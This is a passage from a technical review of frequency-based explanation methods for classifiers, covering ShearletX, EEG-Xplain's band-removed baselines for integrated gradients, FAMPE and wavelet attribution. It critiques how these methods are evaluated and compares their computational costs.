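The hallucination score counts only new edges, so a mask with thousands of weights might still combine existing edges and textures into something the classifier recognises. When a network mistook a football for an iron, ShearletX produced a picture in which the researchers could see the iron. One could test whether the picture shows the reason for the mistake by optimising the mask for a class the network had not predicted. If that class were just as easy to see in the new picture, the mask would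 be creating the resemblance.

### Starting from a band-removed signal

Schmeisser and colleagues' spectral occlusion method for skin lesions shows a map of regions beside separate views of colours and textures. Its reported gain in explanation sensitivity is hard to interpret in practical terms. Researchers use "sensitivity" both for how much an explanation changes after a small change to the input and for how well its scores predict the effect of removing features. Neither measures whether a dermatologist would correctly identify the feature from the picture.

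A method for brain recordings suggests a way to connect band removal and maps more closely. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) explains networks that classify electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. It divides each recording into five standard bands, from 0.5 to 45 Hz. For each electrode and band, it filters the band out of the electrode's signal and uses the result, instead of a blank signal, as the starting point for integrated gradients.

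Integrated gradients add up to the difference in output between the start and end of the path. Here the two ends differ only by the missing band, so the sum over time equals the effect of removing it. The path integral also divides that effect among the moments of the recording, but Ma and Wang report only the sum. They could have calculated the sum by classifying the signal with and without the band. With 19 electrodes and five bands, this takes 96 forward passes, while path integration with 50 steps takes 4,750 forward and backward passes.

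The division is what makes the idea useful for images. If $d_b$ is the image made of band $b$'s waves alone, as before, and $s$ is the class score, each pixel receives

$$r_b[m,n]=d_b[m,n]\int_0^1\frac{\partial s}{\partial x[m,n]}\big(x^{(-b)}+t\,d_b\big)\,dt,\qquad \sum_{m,n}r_b[m,n]=s(x)-s\big(x^{(-b)}\big).$$

This gives a map for each band, and each map adds up to the measured effect of removing that band. In the taxi example, with the margin as the score, the map for the band that holds the weave would add up to 4.9, spread evenly over the image. For the badge classifier, the map for the same band would add up to 0.7, concentrated around the door. The maps would contain fine stripes because each value is a product of two wave-like patterns, so adding up the values in small regions before displaying them would help.

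Starting from a band-removed image doesn't solve the redundancy problem, since the map still adds up to zero if other bands can replace the missing one. The classifier may also handle the filtered image poorly, as in ordinary band removal. But the path gradually restores only one band, so its images are closer to real photographs than the dim ones on a path from a blank image.

Ma and Wang tested their framework on recordings from 64 people, 34 of whom had major depression. For healthy people, one network relied on the band from 8 to 13 Hz at the back of the head, where this rhythm is normally strong. Ma and Wang treat such agreement with medical knowledge as support for the method. But a network could classify people by something other than brain activity, and they note that the importance of the highest band may partly reflect muscle activity.

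They checked the electrode ranking by masking one electrode at a time, and for that network the rank correlation between the ranking and the effect of masking was 0.98 for healthy people. They did not check the frequency bands this way. The results section also describes the band maps as integrated gradients applied to the power in each band, which differs from the procedure in the methods section. The band maps therefore illustrate the idea more than they test it.

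### FAMPE: frequency as a setting

*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) uses frequency bands to compute an ordinary pixel map. Its method, FAMPE, moves an image step by step towards a different prediction and adds up the gradients along the way. At each step it calculates the gradient from 20 altered copies in which low frequencies are weighted by $\alpha$ and high frequencies by $1-\alpha$. An earlier method, AttEXplore, treats all frequencies alike.

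With the best fixed $\alpha$ for each network, FAMPE raised the insertion score by 4% to 15% on four of five networks and made no difference on the fifth. A higher score means that restoring pixels in the order given by the map brings back the network's confidence faster, but it doesn't show which frequencies the network relies on. The best $\alpha$, which was 0.1 for one vision transformer and 0.8 for another, describes which altered copies produce useful gradients. Yavari and colleagues suggest that $\alpha$ may also indicate which band matters to a network, and removing the bands from the images would test this directly.

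Insertion scores also depend on the choice of baseline and the order of removal, as Mehrpanah and colleagues note. Yavari and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by the insertion score on the same 1,000 images that they used for the comparison, which favours FAMPE slightly. As an independent check, they compared the maps with boxes drawn around the objects. FAMPE did significantly better in three of ten comparisons, worse in two and about the same in five. Choosing $\alpha$ separately for each image raised the largest gain in insertion to 24%, but made the maps for one network match the boxes less well. A map that highlights the background may still be correct if the network uses the background.

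### What the extra detail costs

The table gives the approximate computation for one image. The estimates are based on 50 steps for the path methods, and on five wavelet levels and a grid of 49 regions for regional removal.

| Method | Computation | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of ten bands | 11 forward passes | Band edges, fill value |
| WAM, plain gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Type of wavelet, number of levels |
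| WAM, path integration | 50 forward and 50 backward passes | The same, plus the starting image |
| Path from band-removed images, ten bands | 500 forward and 500 backward passes | Band edges, number of steps |
| Removal of one level in one region at a time | 246 forward passes | Type of wavelet, size of regions |
| ShearletX | 300 optimisation steps | Two penalties, type of noise |
| FAMPE with fixed $\alpha$ | 200 forward and 200 backward passes | $\alpha$, boundary between bands, noise |

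Regional removal is the most direct extension of frequency-band ablation, because it measures every effect and needs no gradients. But dividing the evidence more finely makes each effect smaller. In the taxi example, removing the weave from one region lowers the margin by only 0.1, so agreement would stay at 100% for every region. The experimenter therefore has to record margins, and can still miss evidence that neighbouring regions or levels can replace.

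Such searches take a lot of computation on very large images. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) reduces the computation by covering large regions first and dividing only some of them. It then uses Haar wavelets to rank the regions left unresolved. Like band removal, the method needs only the classifier's outputs. However, its levels describe the size of the important region, and a large region can be important because of very fine texture.

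Wavelets also separate frequencies less precisely. Stripes that repeat 40 times across the image and stripes that repeat 50 times fall in the same level, although narrow Fourier bands could separate them. Because the wavelet grid is fixed, an edge's position also affects which levels it appears in. In the row 0, 0, 8, 8, the edge lies between two Haar pairs, so both fine differences are zero and the edge appears only at the coarse level. Moving the edge one pixel to the left gives 0, 8, 8, 8, which has a fine difference of −4. An importance profile for a single image could therefore change after a shift too small to notice. Averaging over several small shifts reduces this effect but multiplies the computation.

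For a whole dataset, starting with ordinary band removal and computing maps only for the bands that change many predictions takes less computation. Maps computed along a path from the band-removed image then show where the evidence is without changing the measured total. If the maps are even across most images, the classifier probably uses a widespread texture or a trace of the camera. If they concentrate on the same part of an object, the experimenter can cover or alter that part to test whether the classifier depends on it.
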